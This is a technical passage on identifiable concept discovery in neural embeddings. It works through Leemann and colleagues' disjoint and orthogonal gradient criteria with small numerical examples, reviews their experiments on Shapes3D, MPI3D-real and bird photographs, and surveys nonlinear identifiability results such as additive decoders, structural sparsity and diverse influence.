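In the four-pixel example, the squared lengths of w₁ and w₂ are 5 and 10, so an encoder that separated the sources would have the gradients (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3). Let D have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which means that e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ − z₂. The encoder's gradients are then

(0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4, −0.1, −0.3).

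Both coordinates respond to all four pixels. To find M without knowing D, take the columns for one pixel from each source, say pixels 1 and 3. They form a matrix with the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1). Its inverse is M, with the rows

(2.5, 2.5) and (5, −5).

Multiplying the encoder's gradients by M gives (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), which have no nonzero positions in common. Multiplying the embedding by M gives Me = (5z₁, 10z₂).

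This works because each pixel belongs to one source, so its column in J_f is a multiple of a single column of D. Pixel 1 has the column (0.2, 0.2), a multiple of (1, 1), and pixel 3 has (0.1, −0.1), a multiple of (1, −1). Pixels 2 and 4 would have returned the same concepts on different scales. Pixels 1 and 2 would not work, because both belong to the first source, so their columns form a matrix without an inverse. K sources require K pixels with linearly independent columns.

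We can prove that no other disjoint solution exists by writing the concept scores as Me = Ez, where E = MD is invertible. If a row of E mixes two sources, the gradient of that concept covers the pixels of both. Because E is invertible, some other row must also contain at least one of these sources. The gradients of the two concepts then overlap on that source's pixels, which contradicts the assumption that they are disjoint. Each row of E therefore contains only one source.

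### No assumption about the distribution

The proof does not depend on how the sources are distributed. Whiteness and wingspan may be strongly correlated, Gaussian, or equal in variance, each of which makes PCA, ICA or both fail. A gradient describes how the encoder's output would change if the pixels of one image changed, regardless of how often white birds with long wings occur in the collection.

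Correlation can still cause problems earlier, during the encoder's training. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method, with or without labels, can separate completely correlated concepts unless it makes further assumptions. Disjoint mechanisms are such an assumption, but they help only if the encoder represents both sources. If z₁ and z₂ were equal in every training image, the four pixels would change only in the proportions (1, 2, 1, 3). The gradients of an encoder that ignored all other changes would be multiples of this one pattern, so D would not be invertible and no choice of M could separate the sources.

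The theorem also requires as many concept directions as there are sources. Suppose there are three sources with disjoint pixels but only two directions. The scores z₁ + z₂ and z₃ have disjoint gradients, so they pass the test even though the first mixes two sources. The proof fails here because the second row no longer has to contain z₁ or z₂. Leemann and colleagues looked for 30 directions in the bird network. If the photographs depend on more than 30 sources, disjoint gradients do not guarantee that each direction corresponds to only one source.

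### Searching with noisy gradients

The closed-form solution uses K pixels of one image, which makes it sensitive to errors. If the response of e₁ to pixel 3 were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the same calculation would return 5z₁ − z₂ as the first concept. Leemann and colleagues therefore use it only to check the theory and otherwise minimise a loss that combines many images:

L(M) = average over x of ‖ A(x)A(x)ᵀ − I ‖².

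A(x) is the matrix obtained by taking the absolute value of every entry of MJ_f(x) and then rescaling each row to length 1. The double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the matrix.

The diagonal entries of A(x)A(x)ᵀ are always 1. The off-diagonal entries measure how much the gradients of two concepts overlap, from 0 if they share no pixels to 1 if they have the same pattern apart from signs. On the original axes of the example, the overlap is 1, so the loss is 2. With the correct M, the loss is 0. To find M, one computes the encoder's gradients for a set of images and runs gradient descent on M, starting from the identity matrix and keeping the encoder fixed. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, the 512 gradients contain about 77 million numbers.

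### Why orthogonality needs two images

If the generator has only independent mechanisms, one can look for a matrix M that makes the rows of MJ_f orthogonal instead of disjoint. The loss is the same except that it omits the absolute values. But a single image no longer determines the answer. In the example, the wrong scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − 2z₂ have the gradients

(0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4, −0.2, −0.6),

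whose dot product is 0.04 + 0.16 − 0.02 − 0.18 = 0. They overlap on every pixel, so the disjoint criterion would reject them, but they are orthogonal.

A second image can expose the mistake. Suppose the second source has twice as strong an effect there, so that w₂ = (0, 0, 2, 6), while w₁ is unchanged. The gradient of z₂ is then half as long as before, and the gradients of the wrong scores become

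(0.2, 0.4, 0.05, 0.15) and (0.2, 0.4, −0.1, −0.3).

The gradients of the wrong scores now have a dot product of 0.15, so they are no longer orthogonal, while those of the true sources still are. But if both sources had doubled their effect, all the gradients would have halved, and the wrong scores would have passed the orthogonality test again.

Leemann and colleagues call the required variation non-equal magnitude ratios. A concept's ratio is the squared length of its gradient in one image divided by the squared length of its gradient in the other. Their second theorem is that Me = PSz again holds if the generator has independent mechanisms, the encoder is faithful, the rows of MJ_f are orthogonal in both images, and no two concepts have the same ratio. In the example, the ratios are 1 for the first source and 4 for the second.

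They illustrate a violation with a sky made of two sources, "left sky" and "right sky", which always affect the pixels in the same way. They suggest that the sources could equally be "lower sky" and "upper sky", although strictly no weighted sum of the left and right halves changes only the upper half. The mixtures that do pass are the sum and the difference of the two sources, which are the brightness of the whole sky and the contrast between left and right. If the halves are equally large in every photograph, these mixtures have orthogonal gradients everywhere, and the criterion cannot distinguish them from the true sources. It could do so with a photograph in which a tree hides most of the right half. The disjoint criterion would rule out the mixtures without such a photograph, because brightness and contrast both involve every pixel of the sky.

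The proof first rescales the concepts so that their gradients all have length 1 in the first image. Any rotation of the rescaled concepts keeps these gradients orthogonal, so the first image alone can't determine the rotation. In the second image, the gradients of the rescaled true sources are still orthogonal but have different lengths, so the only rotations that preserve orthogonality are those that reorder the sources or change their signs. PCA uses unequal variances in the same way, and Leemann and colleagues prove both results with the same lemma.

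The closed-form solution needs only a small matrix from each image. Let G = J_fJ_fᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between the gradients of the embedding's coordinates. For the two images of the example,

| | First row of G | Second row of G |
|---|---|---|
| Image a | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Image b | 0.225, 0.175 | 0.175, 0.225 |

The concept directions are the solutions m of

G_b m = γ G_a m,

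where γ is an unknown number. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. Here (1, 1) is a solution with γ = 1, and (1, −1) is a solution with γ = 0.25. The corresponding scores are e₁ + e₂ = 2z₁ and e₁ − e₂ = 2z₂. The values of γ are the magnitude ratios, taken from image b to image a. If they were equal, every combination of the two directions would also solve the equation, which is the problem with the sky.

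### A restriction on the mixing, not an auxiliary variable

The structure of images thus replaces the auxiliary variable in this setting rather than supplying one. Both criteria of Leemann and colleagues restrict the mixing, not the distribution of the sources, which an auxiliary variable changes. Gresele and colleagues and Hyvärinen and colleagues treat restricting the mixing as a separate route to identifiability.

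An image's gradients could not serve as u either. If the embedding preserves all the sources, the gradients are a function of the embedding, so they fail for the same reason as labels computed from the image.

The additional information comes from the function f itself. The earlier encoder, which adds pixel 1 to pixel 3 and pixel 2 to pixel 4, would produce the same embedding for every image as a faithful encoder with the same matrix D, but the two would have different gradients. The criteria would recover the sources from the faithful encoder but not from the earlier one. A method that uses only embeddings, such as ICA, would give the same answer for both.

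### A parallel with changing variances

The equations resemble those for one kind of auxiliary variable. Suppose the embedding is e = Dz and the sources are uncorrelated within each of several time segments, with variances that change between segments. The covariance matrix of the embeddings in segment u is then DΛ(u)Dᵀ, where Λ(u) is the diagonal matrix of the source variances in that segment. For a faithful encoder and a generator with independent mechanisms, the formula for J_f gives G = DS(z)⁻¹Dᵀ. Both problems involve finding a matrix M that makes two matrices of this form diagonal at once.

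| | Two time segments | Two images |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix to make diagonal | covariance of the embeddings, DΛ(u)Dᵀ | dot products of the gradients, DS(z)⁻¹Dᵀ |
| What changes | the variance of each source | how strongly each source affects the pixels |
| Condition on the changes | no two sources have the same variance ratio | no two sources have the same magnitude ratio |
| Condition on pairs of sources | uncorrelated within each segment | orthogonal effects on the pixels |

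Two images therefore have the same role in the equations as two segments with different variances. This similarity is not a theorem of Leemann and colleagues, and it does not make the image an auxiliary variable. A covariance matrix describes many embeddings, while G describes the encoder's response at one image. The assumption fails for the covariance matrix when sources are correlated, and for G when their effects on pixels overlap.

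Hyvärinen and colleagues note that changes in variance have long been used to separate linear mixtures. In *Blind source separation for non-stationary random fields*, Muehlmann, Bachoc and Nordhausen (2021) apply this idea to measurements spread over a map and divide the map into two regions. They prove that making both regions' covariance matrices diagonal identifies the sources if and only if the ratio of variances between the regions is different for every source. By this rule, the first two segments of the earlier precision example would be enough if the mixing were linear, whereas the theorems for nonlinear mixing required three.

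The two fields have also arrived at similar algorithms. In *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, Parra and Sajda (2003) solve the separation problem with the same kind of equation as G_b m = γG_a m. Leemann and colleagues tried a second loss for independent mechanisms,

log(F₁₁ × … × F_KK) − log det F, with F = MGMᵀ,

which is zero only if F is diagonal. Ziehe, Laskov and colleagues (2004), in *A Fast Algorithm for Joint Diagonalization with Non-orthogonal Transformations*, list the same formula as an established criterion for covariance matrices.

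Experience in the older field suggests that one should not rely on just two images. Parra and Sajda warn that their solution is not robust to estimation errors, which do the most damage when the ratios are nearly equal. Suppose the embedding is rescaled so that G is the identity matrix in the first image, and noise adds 0.01 to the off-diagonal entries of the second image's matrix. With the example's ratios of 1 and 0.25, the estimated directions rotate by less than one degree. If the squared length of w₂ had risen only from 10 to 10.5, making the ratios nearly equal, they would rotate by about 11 degrees.

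Using more matrices reduces this risk, but noise then prevents any single M from making all of them exactly diagonal. Ziehe and colleagues explain that an exact solution for more than two matrices exists only if they share a common structure. One therefore looks for the M that brings them all as close to diagonal as possible, here by minimizing the loss L(M), which averages over images. *Large-Sample Properties of Non-Stationary Source Separation for Gaussian Signals* (Bachoc, Muehlmann and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for time series, such an approximate solution converges to the true sources as the number of segments grows, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of that number. The proof requires the sources' variances to differ clearly in a fixed share of the segments. The result does not automatically carry over to images, because an encoder that is not lazy makes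 systematic errors, which averaging does not remove.

### Only a linear mixing

Both criteria return a single matrix M, so they can undo only a linear mixing. Take the nonlinear encoder e₁ = z₁, e₂ = z₂ + z₁² again, and suppose that the two sources affect disjoint pixels and that the encoder is otherwise lazy. The gradient of e₂ is the gradient of z₂ plus 2z₁ times the gradient of z₁. In an image with z₁ = 0, the gradients of e₁ and e₂ are already disjoint, so both criteria would accept e₁ and e₂ as the concepts. In an image with z₁ = 0.5, the second concept must be e₂ − e₁ for its gradient to be disjoint from that of e₁. Each image has a matrix that separates the gradients perfectly, but no single matrix does so for both.

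In this respect the criteria do less than an auxiliary variable, which can undo a nonlinear mixing. Leemann and colleagues leave nonlinearly encoded sources to future work. The criteria are better suited to finding the matrix that remains once training has made the embedding linear. Both could identify even the rotation left over by encoders like LeJEPA, which PCA and ICA cannot identify, because that rotation changes the encoder's gradients. But the theorems that guarantee a linear embedding describe only how encoders respond to images that can occur, so they do not show that these encoders are lazy.

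## How well do the image-structure criteria work in experiments?

No theorem guarantees that a trained encoder is faithful, so the usefulness of the two criteria, disjoint and orthogonal gradients, depends on how they perform on actual networks. Leemann and colleagues (2023) tested both on embeddings from more than 300 trained models, using about 124 days of GPU time. An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling Embedding Spaces with Minimal Distributional Assumptions* (Leemann, Rong and colleagues, 2022), includes some additional settings. No other group appears to have repeated these tests or tried the criteria on other networks. The closest later work, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), is a theory that covers disjoint and orthogonal effects on the pixels as special cases.

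### Artificial images with known gradients

Leemann and colleagues wrote the image generator for two artificial data sets, so they could compute its Jacobian exactly, construct a faithful encoder and scramble the encoder's coordinates with a random matrix D.

In FourBars, three bars vary from black to white and a fourth moves up and down. No two sources affect the same pixel, but all four always change the image equally strongly, so the magnitude ratios that the orthogonal criterion needs never differ. ColorBar shows one bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position. These effects are orthogonal and vary in strength, but they overlap. The table gives the DCI scores of the closed-form solutions.

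| Criterion | FourBars | ColorBar |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Orthogonal | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Each criterion works perfectly when its assumptions hold, as the theorems predict. But overlapping pixels alone reduced the disjoint criterion's score to 0.26, even with a faithful encoder and noise-free gradients. The closed-form solution uses only a few pixels of one image, however, so the version that minimises a loss over many images may degrade less.

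In a further test, Leemann and colleagues changed the strengths of the effects in FourBars so that both criteria should work, added noise to the gradients and ran 500 steps of gradient descent. Without noise, both criteria scored above 0.9. Scores fell as the noise grew, and the orthogonal criterion always scored slightly lower. Leemann and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity contributes to its weaker results on trained networks. The test covers only random errors, but an encoder that is not lazy makes systematic ones.

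### Correlated sources in rendered scenes

In the main experiment, Leemann and colleagues correlated one pair of the six factors in Shapes3D at a time, with a spread of 0.4, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.4. They then trained four kinds of variational autoencoder designed for disentanglement, each from five random starting points, and applied PCA, ICA and the two criteria to the resulting embeddings. The table shows the DCI score of the original axes, then that of the disjoint criterion.

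| Model | Floor and background colour | Orientation and background colour | Orientation and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 → 0.641 | 0.581 → 0.624 | 0.491 → 0.627 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 → 0.584 | 0.502 → 0.510 | 0.712 → 0.556 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 → 0.666 | 0.613 → 0.664 | 0.659 → 0.748 |
| DipVAE | 0.631 → 0.684 | 0.652 → 0.679 | 0.548 → 0.601 |

The disjoint criterion beat the original axes, PCA and ICA in eleven of the twelve settings. Leemann and colleagues report that its average lead over the orthogonal criterion was 0.047, but the scores in their table give 0.034.

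Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. Only five of the eleven exceed twice the combined standard error of the two scores, and four are smaller than one standard error. This comparison may be too strict. Every method starts from the same trained models, so some of the variation between models cancels out.

The overall score also understates the benefit, because it averages over all six factors, including the four uncorrelated ones, which the autoencoder may already have separated. When the correlated factors were floor and background colour, Leemann and colleagues also computed the score on those two alone. The original axes scored between 0.58 and 0.68, and the two criteria scored between 0.74 and 0.88.

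The largest gain, with BetaVAE and the two colours, is fragile. Plain gradients gave the score of 0.641. Smoothed gradients, which average over noisy copies of each image, gave 0.593, and integrated gradients, which average along a path from a reference image, gave 0.530. With 8,000 steps of gradient descent instead of 20,000, the score was 0.472, below that of the original axes. The original axes also scored unusually low in this case. They scored 0.650 without correlation and 0.666 at a spread of 0.2, where the disjoint criterion slightly lowered the score, to 0.645.

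The other settings depended less on the number of steps. With 8,000 steps, the disjoint criterion still did best in ten of the twelve settings and took about as long as PCA or ICA, which each took about five minutes. With 20,000 steps, it took 19 minutes.

### Why FactorVAE got worse

With FactorVAE and correlated orientation and size, both criteria made the directions worse. The score fell from 0.712 to 0.556 with the disjoint criterion and to 0.595 with the orthogonal one. Overlapping pixels cannot fully explain this, since the disjoint criterion improved the scores of the other three autoencoders on the same kind of images. A failed search is also unlikely, because gradient descent starts from the original axes and presumably moved from there to directions with a lower loss.

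That points to the encoder, which may store some sources nonlinearly or respond to pixel changes that no source can cause. Either fault would mislead the criteria, and the scores do not show which one occurred. The disjoint criterion also lowered FactorVAE's mutual information gap, another measure of disentanglement, for all three pairs of factors, while raising it for every other model. This too suggests that the problem is specific to FactorVAE's encoders.

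Leemann and colleagues checked for linear encoding by changing one factor of an image at a time and recording how the embedding moved. In one DipVAE, each factor moved the embedding along an almost perfectly straight line. In a BetaTCVAE, the disjoint criterion separated the floor and background colours fairly well, but none of the methods separated shape from size. Leemann and colleagues think the network most likely encodes these two nonlinearly. Shape and size also alter the same pixels, which alone would make the disjoint criterion fail. ICA, which does not use pixels, failed as well. This favours the nonlinear explanation, but ICA assumes independence, which did not hold in this data set either. In the first version of their paper, Leemann and colleagues add that linear encoding may be a poor assumption for scenes with several objects.

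### Gaussian sources and stronger correlations

Leemann and colleagues also drew the six factors from a Gaussian distribution, which ICA cannot handle even when the sources are independent. They then gradually increased the correlation between floor and background colour. Up to a correlation of 0.85, the two criteria scored on average 0.145 higher than BetaVAE's axes. At higher correlations the advantage disappeared, possibly because the autoencoder had merged the two colours, in which case no choice of M could separate them.

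In a second series, they correlated more and more pairs of factors, with a correlation of about 0.7 in each pair, until all 15 pairs were correlated. The criteria outperformed the axes by a roughly constant margin. These results are the best evidence that the criteria work whatever the distribution of the sources, although they come from one type of autoencoder and one collection of rendered images.

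### Embeddings of a classifier

Unlike an autoencoder, which must store everything it needs to rebuild the image, a classifier can discard whatever doesn't help it predict the class. Leemann and colleagues also applied the criteria to the Shapes3D classifier on which correlated colours had halved ICA's score. Which of the eight classes an image belonged to depended on its object colour, background colour, shape and orientation, each reduced to two values. The paper's text and appendix differ on which two colours were correlated.

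| Method | No correlation | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.409 |
| Orthogonal criterion | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint criterion | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.435 |

A spread of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8, so ICA loses its advantage only when the correlation is strong. In the first version of their paper, Leemann and colleagues reported that ICA still led by 0.530 to 0.412 at a spread of 0.4, though its score varied widely between runs. At a spread of 0.2, the disjoint criterion leads PCA by only 0.019, less than the standard error of either score.

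In the column without correlation, the disjoint criterion scored 0.369 and ICA scored 0.652. ICA also returns a linear map of the embedding, so a much better matrix existed than the one the disjoint criterion found, and nonlinear encoding cannot explain the gap. The cause may be overlap, because object colour and shape both alter the pixels of the object, or it may be that the classifier is not lazy. The DCI scores alone cannot separate these two causes, but one could measure the overlap directly by comparing pictures that differ in a single factor.

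The number of directions may also matter. Leemann and colleagues looked for four directions in the six-dimensional embedding, presumably because four factors determine the class. The guarantee then requires that the embedding contain no information about the other two factors. The classifier does not need this information, but training does not guarantee its complete removal.

### Photographs of a robot arm

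MPI3D-real contains photographs of a robot arm that vary in seven factors. Leemann and colleagues trained the same four kinds of autoencoder on these photographs, again with three different correlated pairs of factors. The next table gives the DCI scores for each data set, averaged over the twelve settings.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D-real |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.19 |
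| ICA | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Orthogonal criterion | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Disjoint criterion | 0.63 | 0.26 |

On the photographs, neither criterion improved on the original axes on average. The disjoint criterion raised the score in five settings and lowered it in seven. With every pair, it raised DipVAE's score by 0.007 to 0.021 and lowered BetaTCVAE's by 0.034 to 0.056. The orthogonal criterion improved all three BetaVAE scores, in one case from 0.277 to 0.349.

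Leemann and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor embeddings. A BetaVAE reconstructed the background of the photographs but blurred the arm and the object, even after they trained it for more than twice as long. Information about the arm's position may therefore be missing from the embedding, in which case D has no inverse.

This explains why no method scored well, but not why the criteria made BetaTCVAE worse. With one pair of correlated factors, its axes scored 0.383, so the embedding contained enough information for that score. The disjoint criterion still returned directions that scored 0.327, so the gradients must have led it to worse directions. The encoder may not be lazy, or the factors' effects may overlap, since two joints of the same arm move many of the same pixels. The missing information could also have distorted the gradients.

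Comparing Shapes3D with MPI3D-real is a poor test of whether the criteria work on photographs, because the two data sets differ both in how the images were made and in how well the autoencoders learned them. Testing the same photographs with a better encoder would separate these two effects.

### Thirty directions for 200 bird species

The search for 30 directions in the bird network comes closest to the intended use. The network is a ResNet-50 with an added layer that reduces its 2,048 numbers to 512, and it identified the species correctly 77 per cent of the time.

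Nobody knows the true sources of these photographs, so Leemann and colleagues compared the directions with 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, that have a numerical value for each species in the data set. They first split each direction into a positive and a negative half, because "white" and "black" are separate attributes. Next they averaged the scores over each species' photographs. Finally, they matched each half with the attribute that ranked the 200 species most similarly, measured by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

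The table shows the average correlation for the best match, the 10 best and the 30 best. ACE and ConceptSHAP are existing concept discovery methods without identifiability guarantees.

| Method | Best match | Best 10 | Best 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| Orthogonal criterion | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.535 |
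| Disjoint criterion | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

The disjoint criterion has the highest average over 30 matches, but it leads ConceptSHAP by only 0.014. PCA found the best single match, but the quality of its matches then declined quickly, possibly because it requires its directions to be perpendicular. Some of the disjoint criterion's directions are easy to interpret. For example, one runs from black to white birds. Its five highest-scoring photographs show species with values between 39 and 86 for white plumage, and its five lowest-scoring photographs show species with values between 0 and 12.

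These correlations are much weaker evidence than a DCI score. Leemann and colleagues report that PCA and ICA did little better than random directions, so a random direction probably reaches a correlation not far below 0.4. Such a high value is unsurprising because each half can be matched with any of 312 attributes. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a mixture of attributes. If whiteness and wingspan were independent with equal variances, a direction that returned whiteness plus half of wingspan would have a correlation of about 0.89 with whiteness. A direction that tracked the background perfectly might score poorly, because the attributes describe only the birds.

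The experiment also departs from the theorem, which assumes equal numbers of directions, embedding coordinates and sources. Bird photographs vary in pose, lighting and background too, so they probably have more than 30 sources, and several of these can then share one direction. The search may also return directions that the species labels left unconstrained. If the photographs had exactly 30 sources and the encoder were faithful, the extra coordinates would be harmless. All 512 gradients would then be combinations of 30 pixel patterns, and 30 combinations can avoid overlapping only if each contains a single pattern.

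A weak match could therefore result from the wrong number of directions, overlapping pixels, an unfaithful encoder or gaps in the list of attributes. The ratings are also noisy. Leemann and colleagues call the analysis an initial take and leave a better benchmark to future work.

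## Can image structure undo a fully nonlinear mixing?

Leemann and colleagues suspected that one of their autoencoders encoded shape and size nonlinearly, in which case no matrix M could have separated the two. If the mixing h is nonlinear and there is no auxiliary variable u, any guarantee has to come from restrictions on the image generator g. Most methods that rely on such restrictions train a new model instead of analysing an existing encoder. They fit a generator g′ and sources y that reproduce every image, so that g′(y) = g(z), with g′ under the same restriction as g. Whether this recovers the true sources z depends on the map τ that turns z into y, as in the intersection theorem of Squires and Ravikumar. The restriction is strong enough if τ can only reorder the sources and stretch each one separately.

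By the chain rule, the two generators' Jacobians satisfy

J_g′(y) = J_g(z) J_τ(z)⁻¹.

Each learned source's effect on the pixels is therefore a weighted sum of the true sources' effects, and the weights can change from image to image. A restriction on the generator is useful to the extent that it rules out such mixtures.

### Objects that never share a pixel

Disjoint mechanisms, which Leemann and colleagues used to find a linear unmixing, can also undo a nonlinear one if the learned generator has to satisfy them in every image. Take the four-pixel images x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ again, with w₁ = (1, 2, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0, 1, 3), and the wrong sources y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₂ + z₁². In terms of these sources, the image is

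x = y₁w₁ + (y₂ − y₁²)w₂,

so a small increase in y₁ changes the pixels in proportion to w₁ − 2y₁w₂. At y₁ = 0 this is (1, 2, 0, 0), which does not overlap with w₂. At y₁ = 0.5 it is (1, 2, −1, −3), which does, so the second image exposes the wrong model.

The general argument uses a step from the linear case. If both generators have disjoint mechanisms, then in each image every learned source must correspond to a single true source. As in the proof for generalized contrastive learning, this correspondence cannot switch from one image to another. One therefore recovers the sources up to their order and a separate function of each, no matter how they are correlated, as long as their possible values form one connected region.

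In most photographs, some sources affect the same pixels. A bird's plumage colour and wingspan, for example, both affect the pixels of its wings. Brady and colleagues, in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), require only that sources of different objects never affect the same pixel. For a picture of two birds, their theorem guarantees one block of numbers per bird. Each block contains all the information about its own bird and none about the other, but an unknown invertible function may still mix plumage colour and wingspan within it. Nguyen and Fu, in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025), note that such object-centric results amount to recovering individual sources only when every block contains a single source.

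Blocks also require an extra assumption. The birds' heads and bodies occupy separate pixels too, so a model could put both heads in one block and both bodies in the other without any overlap. Brady and colleagues exclude this by assuming that no object splits into parts whose effects on the pixels vary independently.

Two birds that stay well apart in an empty sky satisfy the main condition. If one flies in front of the other, the pixels along its edge depend on both birds. If one casts a shadow on the other, the shaded pixels depend on the first bird's position and the second bird's colour. When a bird is reflected in a pond, its colour and the ripples also affect the same pixels.

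### Effects that add up

Additive decoders, which Lachapelle and colleagues proposed in 2023, allow sources to share pixels as long as their contributions add up:

g(z) = g₁(z₁) + … + g_K(z_K).

Each z_i can be a single source or a block of sources. In a photo of a shop window, for example, every pixel records light from the goods behind the glass plus light the glass reflects from the street.

To see why additivity can identify single sources, write the true sources as functions of the learned ones, z_i = v_i(y), and differentiate g′(y) = g(v(y)) with respect to y₁ and then y₂. The learned generator is additive, so its side of the equation vanishes. For every pixel p this leaves

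Σ_i [ g″_ip · (∂v_i/∂y₁)(∂v_i/∂y₂) + g′_ip · ∂²v_i/∂y₁∂y₂ ] = 0,

where g′_ip and g″_ip are the first and second derivatives of source i's contribution to that pixel. The proof for generalized contrastive learning led to equations of the same form, one for each value of u. Here each pixel supplies one. If 2K of the equations are linearly independent, every product (∂v_i/∂y₁)(∂v_i/∂y₂) must be zero, so no true source depends on two learned ones. For 30 sources, that takes 60 pixel values, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. A pixel's position is not an auxiliary variable, because the distribution of the sources does not change with it. But the pixels can provide the variety of equations for which the earlier theorem needed 61 values of u.

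Having many pixels is not enough, however. If a source always changes the image along the same pattern of pixels, its second derivatives are a multiple of its first derivatives, and the equations are not independent. Both sources in the four-pixel example do this. The wrong model can be written as (y₁w₁ − y₁²w₂) + y₂w₂, which is also a sum of one function of y₁ and one of y₂, so additivity does not rule it out, although disjointness does. The whiteness of a motionless bird has the same problem. Position is easier to identify, because a moving bird affects different pixels at each step.

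Additivity does not require independent sources, and when sources are correlated, it can also let a model generate combinations missing from the training data. Suppose the training pictures show each of two balls at every height, but never both near the top. A model that has learned each ball's contribution separately can still draw both near the top by adding the two contributions.

Occlusion violates additivity badly. Suppose the plumage of a bird brightens from 0.5 to 0.9. A pixel on that bird brightens by 0.4 if the bird is visible there, but doesn't change if another bird covers it. Additivity requires the same change in both cases. Lighting violates it too, since a pixel's brightness is roughly the strength of the light multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. If the light doubles, so does the effect of a change in plumage.

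*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al., 2025) allows the sources of different objects to interact if those interactions are simpler than the ones within an object. The cross-derivatives of order n + 1 must vanish between objects but not within them. Separate pixels correspond to n = 0 and additive decoders to n = 1. The theorems, which again recover blocks, go up to n = 2. This permits a product such as light times reflectance between two blocks if the interactions within each block are more complex. Occlusion still violates the condition, because a pixel at the edge of the front object switches abruptly from one object's colour to the other's, and cross-derivatives of every order can be non-zero there. *Mechanistic Independence* places additive decoders and interaction asymmetry in one framework with orthogonal effects, and its results hold for a wide range of source distributions.

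### A fixed table of sources and pixels

Zheng, Ng and Zhang introduced structural sparsity in 2022 for independent sources. It restricts which sources can affect which pixels. According to *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), each source must have a set of pixels for which it is the only source that affects every pixel in the set. The table gives an example, where 1 means the source affects the pixel.

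| | Whiteness | Wingspan | Beak length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every pixel depends on more than one source, but whiteness is the only source that affects both pixel 1 and pixel 2, and each of the other two sources is likewise the only one that affects both pixels in some other pair. The learned generator must reproduce the images with as few links between sources and pixels as possible. If a model replaced wingspan with wingspan plus whiteness, pixel 3 would depend on all three of the model's sources, and the model would need seven links instead of six unless some effects happened to cancel. Under further technical conditions, fitting such a generator recovers the sources up to their order and a separate function applied to each.

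The table covers all images, so a source and a pixel are linked if the source affects the pixel in even one of them. Passport photographs come close to satisfying the condition, because eyes and mouths are always in roughly the same place. If birds can appear anywhere in the frame, every bird trait affects every pixel in some photograph, so the table contains only ones. Leemann and colleagues' disjointness condition avoids this problem because it allows the pixels that a source affects to differ between images.

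A single source that reaches every pixel, such as the strength of the sunlight, breaks the condition for all the other sources. Sunlight affects every pixel in any set we choose for whiteness, for example. Occlusion is less harmful here than under additivity. If a wing sometimes hides the tail, the pixels where they overlap are linked to the sources of both.

### Sources that dominate some pixels

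Nguyen and Fu consider strict zeros in such a table too demanding and exact orthogonality hard to justify. They instead require that pixels respond to the sources in sufficiently diverse proportions. For two sources, we can plot each pixel as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the two sources. We choose the units so that all the points lie inside the diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Sufficiently diverse influence, as the condition is called, requires the outline of the points to enclose the largest circle that fits inside the diamond, and to touch that circle only where the circle touches the diamond's sides.

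Eight kinds of pixels, with responses (±0.8, ±0.2) and (±0.2, ±0.8), satisfy this condition even though every pixel responds to both sources. If the values are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the condition fails because the outline cuts into the circle, whose radius is 0.71.

The method trains an autoencoder that rebuilds the images exactly and, among all such models, maximises the average of

log det(J_g′ᵀJ_g′).

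This measures the volume that the effects of the learned sources span. Enlarging the effects would increase it indefinitely, so the absolute responses of each pixel must add up to at most a constant C. This limit excludes a rotation for the pixels with responses of 0.8 and 0.2. Their absolute responses add up to 1, but a rotation by 45 degrees raises the total to 1.13. With C = 1, the rotated model has to shrink all effects by that factor, which reduces the area they span to 78 per cent of the original. With responses of 0.7 and 0.3, the total after the rotation is only 0.99, so the rotated model can enlarge its effects to span 102 per cent of the original area, and the method would return the wrong sources.

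If the condition holds at all values of the sources, the theorem guarantees that the sources can be recovered up to their order and a separate function applied to each. It does not require an auxiliary variable, independent sources or zeros in the Jacobian. There must be at least twice as many pixels as sources, and more pixels make the condition easier to meet. A second theorem requires the condition only at enough densely spaced source values and bounds the resulting error.

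Nguyen and Fu say that each source must strongly raise some observed values and strongly lower others. Plumage whiteness would fail this requirement, because increasing it doesn't darken any pixel. But the requirement seems unnecessary, because flipping the sign of all of one pixel's responses doesn't change the volume or the sum of absolute values.

Lighting is a more serious obstacle. If one lamp lights a plain bird in front of a plain wall, the wall pixels depend only on the lamp, but the plumage pixels all depend on the lamp and the plumage colour in the same proportion. No pixel is dominated by plumage colour, so the condition fails.

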